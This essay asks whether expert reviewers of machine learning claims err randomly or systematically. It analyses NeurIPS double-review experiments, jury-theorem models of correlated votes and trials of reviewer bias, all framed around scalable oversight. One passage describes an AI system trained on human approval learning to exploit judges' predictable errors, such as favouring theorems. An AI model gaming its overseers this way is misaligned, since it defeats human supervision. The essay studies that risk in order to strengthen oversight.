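# Do Expert Judges of Machine Learning Claims Err Systematically or Only Randomly?

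## What separates systematic from random error, and why oversight depends on it

Machine learning researchers spend much of their working time judging other researchers' technical claims, such as when they referee conference papers, choose which published methods to build on, or check whether a proof or an explanation holds. An expert judge here is a person with research experience in machine learning who assesses such a claim. Some of these judges' mistakes are random errors, which vary independently between judges or occasions, so averaging many judgments reduces them. Others are systematic errors, which lean the same way across judges, or across a recognisable class of claims, and remain after averaging. How much expert error is systematic is an empirical question, and it matters for AI safety because several proposals for supervising advanced AI systems rely on people answering small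 technical questions correctly.

Suppose a paper claims that method A beats method B by two percentage points of accuracy on some test, when in fact the two do equally well if given equal care. A judge might accept the claim because she was tired and misread a column. Another might favor the family of methods that A belongs to. Or perhaps hardly any judge thinks to ask whether the researchers tuned B, the baseline (the existing method they compare A with), as hard as they tuned A. The statistics can also mislead judges. Researchers often estimate accuracy by cross-validation, which means training and testing a method on several overlapping splits of the same data. Because the splits overlap, their results are correlated, which makes the uncertainty of the average hard to estimate (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2003). A judge who learned a textbook formula that ignores the overlap can mistake a chance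 gap for a real one, and so can every colleague who learned the same formula.

### Conference reviews and leaf judgments

Much of the evidence about expert judges comes from conferences, where the field does most of its formal reviewing. The *Main Track Handbook* (2026) of NeurIPS, one of the largest, describes a typical procedure. Authors submit an anonymous paper with at most nine pages of main text. Reviewers bid on the papers they would like to read, the organisers use those bids to help assign papers, and each reviewer writes a review. The authors reply. The reviewers then read one another's reviews, discuss the paper and sometimes change their minds. An area chair, who manages the reviewing of a group of papers, recommends a decision, and more senior chairs help settle it. Even conscientious reviewers check only part of a paper. They need not read the supplementary material, and for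 theory papers, NeurIPS's *2026 Reviewing Guidelines* ask them to examine the core arguments closely enough to be confident in the results, but do not expect them to verify every line.

Accepting a paper is also different from judging its claims to be true. NeurIPS has reviewers consider quality, which covers whether the evidence supports the claims, alongside clarity, significance and originality. AISTATS, another machine learning conference, has reviewers assess soundness and significance separately. A true claim can fail on the other criteria. NeurIPS gives the example of a paper showing that a linear classifier cannot separate a nonlinear decision boundary. Even if the paper proved this rigorously, explained it clearly and pointed to its importance, reviewers should mark it down for originality because readers already know it. Two reviewers can therefore agree that method A beats method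 B but disagree about the paper because one finds the gain useful and the other finds it dull, and it is hard to say that either has made an error. Acceptance decisions are the most plentiful data on expert judgment, but they mainly reflect a paper's merit and are only indirect evidence of whether its claims are true.

Scalable oversight methods, which are meant to let people supervise AI work they could not check unaided, need judgments of truth. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the idea in its research agenda *Cognitive Science* as reducing hard problems to easier ones on which human judgment is reliable. For example, an AI system that claims method A beats method B might have to defend the narrower claims that both methods had the same tuning budget, that the gap exceeds the usual variation between training runs, and that no test data leaked into training.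 Each of these splits further, until a question is small enough for a person to answer directly, such as whether two configuration files allow the same number of trials. A human answer to a question at the bottom of this tree is called a leaf judgment. In debate, the best-known method of this kind, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human judges only a small part of the dispute. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes formal versions in which an algorithm needs only a few human judgments to catch a wrong claim.

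Protocols that break a question into subtasks depend heavily on the human judgment of each one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) objects that current protocols assume one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. It argues that some subtasks will lack clear criteria, and that human judgment on some of those may be "systematically flawed". Its example is deciding how relevant an experiment on one specially built model is to whether a different, more capable model is covertly pursuing its own goals. The paper still expects decomposition to help wherever the subtasks are easier to judge than the whole, but leaves open how often that is the case. The kind of error matters at least as much as the amount. A formal model from UK AISI makes the reason explicit: repeated sampling can filter out random noise in human answers, while a systematic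 mistake forces the protocol to find different questions.

### The error that averaging leaves behind

Suppose each judge estimates A's true lead over B, in points, and her error is her estimate minus the true lead. The bias, b, is the average error over many judges and many claims of this type. The variance, σ², is the average squared distance of the errors from b, so σ measures their spread. The correlation between judges, ρ, measures how closely two judges' errors on the same claim move together. If ρ is zero, knowing one judge's error doesn't help you guess the other's, and if ρ is one, the two errors are identical.

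It helps to split each error into three pieces. There is the bias b, which is the same for every judge and every claim. There is a piece that all judges share on a particular claim but that changes from claim to claim, with variance ρσ². What remains belongs to the individual judge and has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging n judges divides only this last variance by n, so the mean squared error of their average is

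MSE = b² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

For a single judge this reduces to b² + σ², bias squared plus noise squared. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this equation trivial and yet extremely important in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*. The variance term is standard statistics. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University derive it for the averaged predictions of many decision trees, and show that the variance falls no further than ρσ² as the number of trees grows.

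Put in b = 0.5, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.3, so that judges overrate A's lead by half a point on average:

| Judges averaged | Bias (b²) | Shared on each claim (ρσ²) | Individual ((1 − ρ)σ²/n) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| Unlimited | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.55 |

Five judges achieve most of the error reduction that any number could. With independent judges (ρ = 0), the error would be 0.45 for five and 0.25 for an unlimited panel, so here a fairly modest correlation causes slightly more of the error that adding judges cannot remove than a bias of half a point does.

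Averaging over judges removes neither the bias nor the shared piece. If we knew that judges overrate new methods by half a point, we could subtract half a point and remove the 0.25. We couldn't correct the shared piece this way, because it pushes the panel too high on some claims and too low on others, and averages to zero over many claims. Such correlated errors hardly matter when estimating the average lead of new methods across a thousand papers, but they are as hard to remove as bias when judging one paper, or one leaf.

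### Majority votes

Often the judgment is a yes or no, such as whether A beats B. The classic result for this case is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each judge is right with the same probability, above one half, and the judges err independently, then the accuracy of a majority vote rises towards 100 per cent as the (odd) number of judges grows. If each judge is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote of three is right 78 per cent of the time and a majority vote of five 84 per cent. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, put the figure for fourteen at 93.8 per cent, with a fair coin to break ties. If experts err independently on one leaf judgment in five, a majority vote of nine errs on only about one in fifty. Under these conditions, the rate of human error on leaves would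 depend mostly on how many experts one could pay for.

The assumption that reviewers err independently can fail even when they write their reviews separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that common causes correlate votes even when no voter influences another. Reviewers of one paper look at the same tables and share concepts and methods learned in similar places. If the tables mislead one reviewer, they will probably mislead the next. Withholding other people's reviews prevents copying but doesn't remove these common causes.

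An old model of dependent voting shows that a small correlation between votes can stop a large panel from being more accurate than a single judge. Each judge follows an outside "opinion leader" with probability π and otherwise decides independently, and the leader is as accurate as the judges. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows that the correlation between two votes is then ρ = π². Suppose everyone is right 70 per cent of the time. When the leader is wrong, each judge is right with probability 0.7(1 − π), and once that falls below one half, a very large panel is certain to follow the leader into the mistake. This happens when π exceeds 2/7, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08. Above that value, the majority of an unlimited panel is right exactly when the leader is, which is 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single judge. Adding judges can even reduce accuracy.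 At ρ = 0.3, the same formulas give 74 per cent for a majority of five, but accuracy then falls back towards 70 per cent as the panel grows.

The opinion leader could be a famous paper or a habit of the field rather than a person. But the model is harsh, because it assumes that whatever misleads the judges does so as often as a single judge errs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a gentler version, in which the circumstances of some questions help judges towards the truth and those of others mislead them. Suppose judges are right 80 per cent of the time on four fifths of claims and 30 per cent of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is again 70 per cent. As the panel grows without limit, its majority vote becomes right on every claim in the larger group and wrong on every claim in the smaller one, so its accuracy levels off at 80 per cent. The correlation between votes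 in this example is about 0.19, and at that correlation the opinion-leader model would have kept the panel at 70 per cent. The correlation coefficient alone therefore does not determine the ceiling, which also depends on the share of claims that most judges get wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect in a panel of nine older language models from seven model families. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard survey-sampling formula, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), converts k votes with average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent votes. It gave about 2.2 for the nine models, and adding more similar models could not raise the number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of the items and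 its best member on 71.8 per cent, while independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 per cent. The formula also applies to human experts, but the value 0.39 does not, because these judges were machines and their task was very different from a dispute over a baseline. If the experts' errors had a correlation of 0.3, five experts would be equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones, and a panel of any size to no more than about 3.3.

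### Which errors more judges can remove

Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide scatter in judgment into finer categories, which strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* describes with examples. Level noise is a difference between people's averages, as when one judge sentences bank robbers more severely than another. Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases. Occasion noise is variation within one person, such as a radiologist reading the same mammogram differently on different days. For expert judges of technical claims, it is convenient to group level and pattern noise as a judge's fixed quirks and compare them with the errors that judges share. The examples in the table are invented.

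| Error | Example | Ask the same judge again | Ask more judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise that changes with the occasion | A tired reviewer misreads a column | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| One judge's fixed quirk | A reviewer distrusts every result on small data sets | Stays | Shrinks, if other judges have other quirks |
| Error that most judges share | Nobody notices that the authors barely tuned B | Stays | Stays |
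| Error that features of the claim predict | Judges overrate any method that comes with a theorem | Stays | Stays, but a correction can remove it |

A reviewer's quirk is a systematic error in her own judgments, since she would make the same mistake tomorrow. But researchers don't choose their reviewers, so which quirks they face is a matter of luck, and a second reviewer with other habits may well offset the first one's error. Quirks therefore show up as consistency when a study has people repeat their own judgments, and as noise when it compares judgments from different people.

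Predictable errors overlap with shared ones, but they are worth separating because an organiser can correct for them. When the direction of an error follows from something visible, such as the presence of a theorem, the organiser can adjust the scores, warn the judges or send such claims to a different check. In Kohli's panel, for example, all nine models were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, and about half of those shared errors were false reports of a contradiction. But an AI system in training can exploit the same predictability. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval concentrates a system's remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. If a judge always overrates theorems, training on that judge's approval rewards the system for producing theorems, whereas random errors leave no consistent pattern to exploit.

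### What disagreement can and cannot reveal

Random error is easier to measure than systematic error. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein compare judgment to teams shooting at targets. One team's shots cluster tightly around the bull's-eye, another's cluster just as tightly somewhere else, and a third's scatter widely. From the back of the targets, where the bull's-eye isn't visible, the scatter is still obvious, but nobody can tell the accurate cluster from the misplaced one.

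Subtracting one judge's error from another's on the same claim cancels both the bias and the shared part of the random error. The average squared difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is 1.4 in the worked example whether the bias is half a point or ten points. Half of that, 0.7, is the part of the squared error that averaging would have removed. The 0.55 that remains even with an unlimited panel does not affect how much the judges disagree.

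Full agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Sasahara and colleagues note that an observer who sees only the votes cannot tell a panel that is unanimously right from one that is unanimously wrong. If five judges are independent and each is right 70 per cent of the time, a unanimous verdict is correct 98.6 per cent of the time. In the opinion-leader model with ρ = 0.3, that falls to about 88 per cent. Kohli found that unanimous panels of nine models were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, while independence would predict about 0.02 per cent. This matters for conferences too, because NeurIPS tells its reviewers that chairs rarely overrule a unanimous assessment.

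To find shared error, a study has to score judgments against ground truth, an answer that doesn't depend on the judges' own habits, such as the result of an experiment. Kohli also estimated that panels of ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice the figure for the models. But the correct answer in those data was whatever most of 100 annotators had chosen. Any mistake that most of them made was counted as correct, so the estimate for humans is probably too high.

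This limits what each kind of study can detect. In a consistency experiment, two committees review the same papers without knowing of each other. Their disagreements reflect the combined effect of occasion noise and quirks on judgments of merit, but if both committees believe the same false claim, it counts as agreement. Randomised trials change one thing, such as whether reviewers see the authors' names, and compare the average scores. If that feature has no bearing on whether a claim is true, a trial can reveal a predictable bias without ground truth about any paper. It can do this only for features that somebody thought to vary.

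An experimenter who plants errors in papers knows where those errors are, and so can see which ones most reviewers miss, at least among mistakes that people know how to invent. Forecasts that researchers make before an experiment can reveal the direction and size of a bias, but only on questions that an experiment can settle.

Other researchers can test claims that have already passed review by trying to reproduce a paper's result or by re-evaluating published methods under equal conditions. If the published results that differ from the new ones are mostly too favorable, the error is systematic, though it could come from what authors choose to submit as much as from what reviewers accept. Cases in which a whole field believed something false are the most direct proof that experts can share an error. They cannot be used to estimate how often this happens, because nobody can count the mistakes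 a field has yet to discover.

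## Reviewing the same paper twice: how much judges disagree

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent a sample of its submissions to two separate committees and compared their decisions. These consistency experiments are the most direct measurements of how much the verdict on a machine learning paper depends on who reviews it.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran as programme chairs of the 2014 conference. They chose about 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random. They split the reviewers randomly into two groups, but divided the area chairs by hand so that each group had the necessary expertise. The area chairs, but not the reviewers, knew which papers had a second committee. Four papers dropped out, leaving 166.

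Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the 2021 version of the experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They gave each chosen paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then randomly split them between two copies of the paper. No committee member knew about the experiment, but the submitting authors did and were supposed to answer each set of reviews independently. The analysis covers the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews went out.

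| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Acceptances that the other committee did not share | 49% | 51% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

About half of the accepted papers would have changed if NeurIPS had rerun the process with other reviewers. The disagreement rate across all submissions looks milder because most papers are rejected, so even two committees choosing at random would often agree. If each accepts a share a of papers at random, they disagree on 2a(1 − a) of them, or 35.1 per cent at the 2021 acceptance rate of 22.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the chance agreement from the observed agreement and dividing the result by one minus the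 chance agreement. Random selection scores zero on average, and perfect agreement scores one. For 2021, kappa is (0.770 − 0.649)/(1 − 0.649), or about 0.34. In both years, the committees' agreement was about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

The 2021 figure somewhat understates disagreement, because it counts as agreement 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without them, disagreement rises to 26.6 per cent and kappa falls to 0.31. The committees also disagreed more because, for 50 papers, the authors responded only on the copy with the higher average score. The 2014 sample was so small that its 95 per cent interval for disagreement runs from about 19 to 33 per cent. The two experiments give no sign that reviewing became noisier as the conference grew, but they could not have detected a modest change.

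No conference seems to have repeated the design since. A 2026 experiment at NeurIPS instead randomised whether reviewers could consult a language model. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, describes the two earlier experiments as the only direct measurements, and estimates the disagreement at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, from its public scores. In simulations for 2017 to 2025, two committees of the usual size disagreed on 20 to 25 per cent of papers, with no robust trend. The true rates may be higher, because the same method, assuming four reviewers per committee, gave 21.9 per cent for the 2021 experiment, in which the real committees disagreed on 26.6 per cent.

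### Stricter thresholds

Beygelzimer and colleagues could check whether committees agree more on the very best papers, because NeurIPS highlights a few accepted papers as "orals" and "spotlights", and area chairs had marked which of their other recommendations could move up or down. The table shows what would have happened at different thresholds.

| Papers counted as accepted | Acceptance rate | Disagreement | Chance | Acceptances not shared | Kappa |
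|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 5.4% | 5.9% | 89% | 0.08 |
| All except those that could move down | 16.0% | 20.3% | 26.9% | 63% | 0.25 |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 23.0% | 35.1% | 51% | 0.34 |
| Also rejections that could move up | 34.4% | 29.4% | 45.1% | 43% | 0.35 |

Disagreement falls as the conference becomes stricter, but only because both committees reject nearly everything. Kappa also falls, and at the strictest level the choice is close to random: one committee of each pair highlighted 29 papers in all, the other 25, and only three papers appeared on both lists. Three papers is very little evidence, and committees choose highlights partly for their broad appeal. But the middle rows are based on more papers and show the same trend. Accepting more papers than NeurIPS did would have left kappa about the same.

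### What the committees disagreed about

Many papers fall near the borderline for acceptance, and much of this disagreement is about their merit. When Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the chairs what the other committee had written, the chairs called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement in 48 per cent of their answers. They stood by their own committee's decision in 45 per cent and preferred the other committee's in 7 per cent. The answers cover only 99 of the 203 disputed papers. Disagreement between the committees' recommendations also drops from 23 to 16 per cent if an acceptance that could move down counts as agreeing with a rejection, and a rejection that could move up counts as agreeing with an ordinary acceptance.

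In other cases, one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. NeurIPS had promised to accept any paper that at least one committee wanted, unless it had a fatal flaw. It rejected four papers under that exception, including one that the accepting committee had chosen as a spotlight. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. These cases are much closer to judgments of truth than disputes over novelty are.

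Two committees could each be unanimous and still reach opposite decisions, as happened on 24 papers. Committees also disagreed on the narrower question of which papers to flag for a separate ethics review. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but they had only three in common (kappa of about 0.11). Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the low overlap to uncertainty about which papers to flag.

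### How much of a score do reviewers share?

Cortes and Lawrence went back to the 2014 scores to find where the inconsistency came from. They modelled the score that reviewer j gave to paper i as

y_ij = f_i + b_j + ε_ij.

Here f_i is the part of the score that all reviewers of the paper share, b_j is the reviewer's general leniency or severity, and ε_ij is the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. Fitting the model to about 6,000 scores gave variances of 1.28 for f_i, 0.24 for b_j and 1.27 for ε_ij. Once leniency is removed, the shared part makes up 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or 50 per cent, of the remaining variance. This is the source of the often repeated statement that half of a reviewer's score is subjective.

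The subjective share may well be larger than half. Cortes and Lawrence's model predicts a correlation of 0.50 between the scores of two single reviewers. Averages of three reviewers should correlate more strongly, because averaging shrinks the individual part, and the fitted variances imply 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55 with a standard error of 0.065, about three standard errors lower. Cortes and Lawrence took this result to be consistent with their model, but they compared it with the 0.50 for single reviewers. A correlation of 0.55 between committees implies that only about 29 per cent of the variance in one reviewer's score carries over to a separate committee. Huang gets 26 to 32 per cent for 2021 by the same calculation, depending on whether each committee had four reviewers or three.

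Discussion is a plausible reason for the gap. Reviewers on one committee often move closer together as they discuss a paper, and their convergence is then included in the model's f_i even though a separate committee wouldn't share it. Huang suspects the same effect in the ICLR scores. If so, agreement within a committee partly reflects discussion, and anyone who treats it as evidence about the paper will be overconfident.

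### Scores against citations

Agreement between committees doesn't show that either was right, so Cortes and Lawrence used citations as an outside standard. Seven years after the conference, they counted each paper's citations and correlated the logarithm of one plus the count with the reviewers' average quality scores. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Of the 1,264 rejected papers, they could trace only 680, most of which had appeared in other venues. Among these, the correlation was 0.22, weak but clearly above zero. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

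They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and poor at identifying good ones. That fits the low agreement on orals and spotlights in 2021. But the zero correlation among accepted papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because these papers had already passed a cut based largely on the same scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. The missing rejected papers could also have raised or lowered the correlation among rejected papers.

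Citations are a poor measure of correctness. A correct theorem about a minor question may attract almost none, while a convenient dataset or a popular but mistaken explanation can attract thousands, so a reviewer who judged soundness perfectly could still have failed to predict citations. The 2014 reviewers scored likely impact separately, and their instructions said that work could be technically correct and well executed yet unlikely to matter much. The impact score correlated slightly better with citations, at 0.16. Citations are even less useful for detecting errors that reviewers share, because the people who cite papers belong largely to the community that reviews them. If most of that community believed a false claim, reviewers would score it highly and later papers would cite it.

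Reviewers' stated confidence in their reviews was the best predictor of citations, with a correlation of 0.25. Confidence also correlated at 0.39 between the two committees, so some property of the papers seems to have influenced both. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and later makes papers easier to cite. We can't tell from these data whether clear papers were also more often correct.

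### Do two reviewers notice the same problems?

Two committees can also reject a paper for unrelated reasons, which counts as agreement if only their decisions are compared. Comparing individual criticisms is more informative. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* for 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, covering the physical, biological and health sciences. None came from a machine learning venue. For the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human reviews and from reviews by three language models that newer ones have since surpassed.

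They also compared criticisms across reviewers. Two criticisms counted as similar if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. Among all pairs with one criticism from each of two human reviewers, 3.4 per cent were similar, compared with 20.9 per cent for two AI reviewers.

The first figure makes human overlap look rarer than it is. If two people wrote identical lists of nine distinct criticisms, only nine of the 81 possible pairs would match, or 11 per cent. Kim and colleagues therefore also report coverage, the share of one reviewer's criticisms that another reviewer also made, which was 25.8 per cent for two humans. List length also distorts the comparison with AI, because human reviews averaged 8.8 criticisms, while AI reviews were limited to five and averaged 4.2. Multiplying each pair rate by the average length gives roughly 0.3 matches per criticism for humans and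 0.9 for AI reviewers, so the gap is closer to threefold than sixfold. The human pair rate is also uncertain, because a language model did the matching and wrongly matched about 3 per cent of dissimilar pairs in a test. The published figures include a statistical correction for such mistakes.

Human reviewers of the same paper made few of the same criticisms, though most of their criticisms were correct. The scientists judged 92 per cent of criticisms correct for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper and 79 per cent for the worst-rated. Papers seem to have many real problems, and reviewers mostly seem to pick different ones, so adding reviewers should reduce the number missed.

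For 908 of the criticisms, a second scientist independently judged whether the point was correct and clearly stated. This is a much smaller question than whether to accept a paper, and closer to a leaf judgment. The two scientists agreed 86 per cent of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28. Kappa is low despite the high agreement because most criticisms were correct, so chance alone would give about 80 per cent agreement. Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure that Kim and colleagues prefer when answers are this lopsided, gives 0.82.

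Overlap may be higher in machine learning. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that one human review covered 27 per cent of the concerns in other human reviews at ICLR, against 14 per cent at *Nature Communications*. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analysed the public reviews of 298 papers from the 2021 experiment. The other committee made 34 per cent of reviewers' claims at some level of detail and restated 12 per cent exactly. Those rates count a match with anyone on a committee of three or four, so they are not comparable with the rates for two individuals.

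Liu and colleagues then had a language model check the claims against 101 of the papers. The papers contradicted 18 per cent of the concrete claims. If reviewers' misreadings were independent, a criticism that two committees reached separately should be right more often than one that a single committee made, but the rates differed by less than a percentage point. This may reflect shared error, or it may be because the model read the final versions of the papers. Authors are presumably most likely to add a missing experiment when both committees ask for it, and the check would then mark a correct criticism as false.

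Area chairs relied on how many reviewers raised an issue. Their decision notes mentioned 6 per cent of the issues raised by one reviewer and 56 per cent of those raised by three or more. Whether an issue was correct had no detectable effect on whether it was mentioned.

Reviewers' criticisms at ICLR have recently become more alike. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) measured the overlap between two reviews by dividing the number of problems they share by the number in the shorter list. This overlap rose from 12.0 per cent in the 2026 round to 21.3 per cent in the 2027 round. Pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as containing AI-written text overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged pairs of the same paper. This doesn't prove that language models caused the rise, and overlap also grew among unflagged reviews. But if reviewers increasingly consult the same few models, they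 could start making the same errors where they used to make different ones, which would increase agreement without improving accuracy.

### Agreement on a mistake

Both consistency experiments show that random error is large, at least in judgments of merit. They cannot reveal an error that all reviewers share, because it counts as agreement. Cortes and Lawrence call f_i a paper's "objective quality", but their model defines it only as whatever reviewers have in common, so it includes any misjudgment they all share. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of a conference that accepts papers according to how many references they list, where two committees would agree perfectly and both be wrong. They add that, since some errors are inevitable, inconsistent ones may be preferable, because a consistent error would exclude the same kind of paper every time.

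More committees would not solve this. Liu and colleagues took a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area from how many they have seen only once or twice, and applied it to reviewers' criticisms. The result suggests that a typical paper has about 90 issues that further reviewers of the same kind would eventually raise, and that one reviewer raises around 6 per cent of them. The estimate excludes issues that nobody in the pool would think to raise.

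Similarly, some of the 99 papers that both committees accepted in 2021 may contain an incorrect proof that neither committee noticed. Measuring how common this is requires a separate check, such as planting errors in papers and counting how many the reviewers miss.

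## Randomised trials of what sways reviewers

Randomised trials can detect a bias that all reviewers share, which would have appeared as agreement in the consistency experiments. In trials at computer science conferences, some features changed scores substantially, while others that psychologists had good reason to suspect had no detectable effect.

### Author names and earlier rejections

WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, used to show reviewers who had written each paper. To test whether this mattered, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, split the conference's reviewers at random into two groups of 121. Each of 500 papers went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and affiliations and two who could not, though 47 papers received only three reviews. They then modelled the odds that a reviewer who saw the names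 would recommend acceptance, using the blind reviewers' scores as a measure of the paper's quality.

Among papers of equal measured quality, having an author from a top company multiplied the odds of a favorable recommendation by 2.10 (95 per cent interval 1.3 to 3.4), which would raise a 30 per cent chance to 47 per cent. The multiplier was 1.63 for a famous author (1.05 to 2.5) and 1.58 for an author from a top university (1.1 to 2.3). It was 0.78 for a female author, but the interval of 0.55 to 1.1 includes 1, which would mean no effect. The disadvantage for women became statistically significant only when Tomkins and colleagues pooled their result with earlier experiments. Reviewers showed no clear preference for papers from their own country (1.15, interval 0.7 to 1.9).

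These estimates may be too high. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) shows that a test of this kind can report a nonexistent bias at least half the time, even when its nominal false alarm rate is below 5 per cent. If famous authors write better papers, any quality that the blind reviewers' scores missed would look like an effect of fame. Those scores were a rough measure of quality, since the scores of two blind reviewers correlated at only 0.38. Reviewers who saw names also bid on 22 per cent fewer papers, and their bids leaned towards papers from top universities and companies, so the two groups may have differed in more than whether they saw names.

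Other evidence is mostly consistent with this. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) covers 5,027 submissions to ICLR, which began hiding authors' names in 2018, and reports that the scores of the most prestigious authors then fell significantly. The study compared different years rather than running a trial, and other things also changed between those years. Tomkins and colleagues also describe a trial in orthopaedics in which every reviewer judged the same fictitious manuscript, so its quality did not have to be measured. The manuscript was attributed to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, and of the 119 reviewers who finished, those who saw the names were significantly more favourable. The result was less clear-cut in an economics trial with 1,498 papers. Showing names made no significant difference to authors at top institutions but helped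 those in the middle tier.

A previous rejection can also sway reviewers, though it reveals little about a paper's contents. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues tested this in *Prior and Prejudice* (2020) with 133 people who hoped to become reviewers for ICML, another large machine learning conference. Each reviewed one of 19 unpublished papers as if for ICML 2020. Each paper had a short author checklist on its first page. For about half of the reviewers, chosen at random, the checklist also said that NeurIPS 2019 had rejected the paper. Those reviewers scored the papers 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (interval 0.24 to 1.30) and were just as confident in their scores as the others.

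The participants were mostly master's students, junior doctoral students and recent graduates, so the result may not hold for senior reviewers. But they do not seem to have been careless. ICML invited the 52 who wrote the strongest reviews to join its reviewer pool and gave them a mentor. According to *Experiments with the ICML 2020 Peer-Review Process*, area chairs rated 30 per cent of these recruits' reviews above expectations, compared with 14 per cent of reviews from the main pool.

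A past rejection gives reviewers some reason to mark a paper down, but it is weak evidence of quality when a second committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. A reviewer who has just read the paper has much better evidence. The label also creates a larger problem by linking judgments that would otherwise be independent. If one committee rejects a good paper by bad luck and the next marks it down for having been rejected, the second committee's error is correlated with the first's.

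### Citations and padding

Reviewers might also favor papers that cite them. Organisers can't randomise a submission's bibliography, so Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) ran an observational study, *Cite-seeing and Reviewing*, of 1,314 papers at ICML 2020 and at EC 2021, a conference on economics and computation. Within each paper, they compared the scores of reviewers the paper cited with the scores of reviewers it didn't, adjusting for expertise, seniority and how much each reviewer had wanted to read the paper.

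At EC, reviewers whose work a paper cited scored it 0.23 points higher on a five-point scale than uncited reviewers did (interval 0.06 to 0.40). At ICML, which used a six-point scale, a regression put the difference at 0.16 points (0.05 to 0.27). A stricter comparison matched cited and uncited reviewers with similar characteristics and found a difference of 0.42 points (0.10 to 0.73), but only 60 papers had suitable pairs. One extra point from a single reviewer moved a paper up the conference ranking by 11 per cent on average, so an extra 0.23 points would move it up by two or three per cent.

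One innocent explanation for part of this gap is that researchers readily notice when a paper ignores their own relevant work, and may rightly lower their scores. Stelmakh and colleagues searched for such complaints and found only three at EC and three among the 63 reviews by uncited reviewers that they checked at ICML. They excluded those papers from the EC analysis and the matched ICML comparison, but not from the ICML regression.

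It is harder to rule out that cited reviewers like a paper because they share its assumptions. This would be worse than vanity because conferences try to assign papers to people who work on similar topics, so papers built on a mistaken approach would tend to reach reviewers who believe in it.

The trial that controlled content most tightly tested how people judge reviews rather than papers. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) took ten reviews from NeurIPS 2022 and lengthened them without adding anything useful, by repeating the summary in other sections, copying in the paper's abstract and writing out the multiple-choice answers as text. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755. They asked 458 reviewers and area chairs who had not handled these papers to rate either the short or the long version of one review.

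The long versions scored 4.29 on a seven-point scale and the short ones 3.73. If we pick one rating of each version at random, the long version is rated higher 64 per cent of the time (interval 60 to 69 per cent), counting each tie as half. Area chairs also showed the bias, though the estimate for them was smaller (0.39 points, against 0.58 for reviewers) and less certain. The raters knew that nothing depended on their answers, so they might be more careful when rating reviews for a prize.

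The same study also found a less surprising bias, using matched observations rather than a trial. Authors rated reviews that recommended accepting their paper 1.4 points higher than reviews of similar length and quality that recommended rejecting it. People with no stake in the paper showed no strong trend of this kind.

### First speakers and first scores

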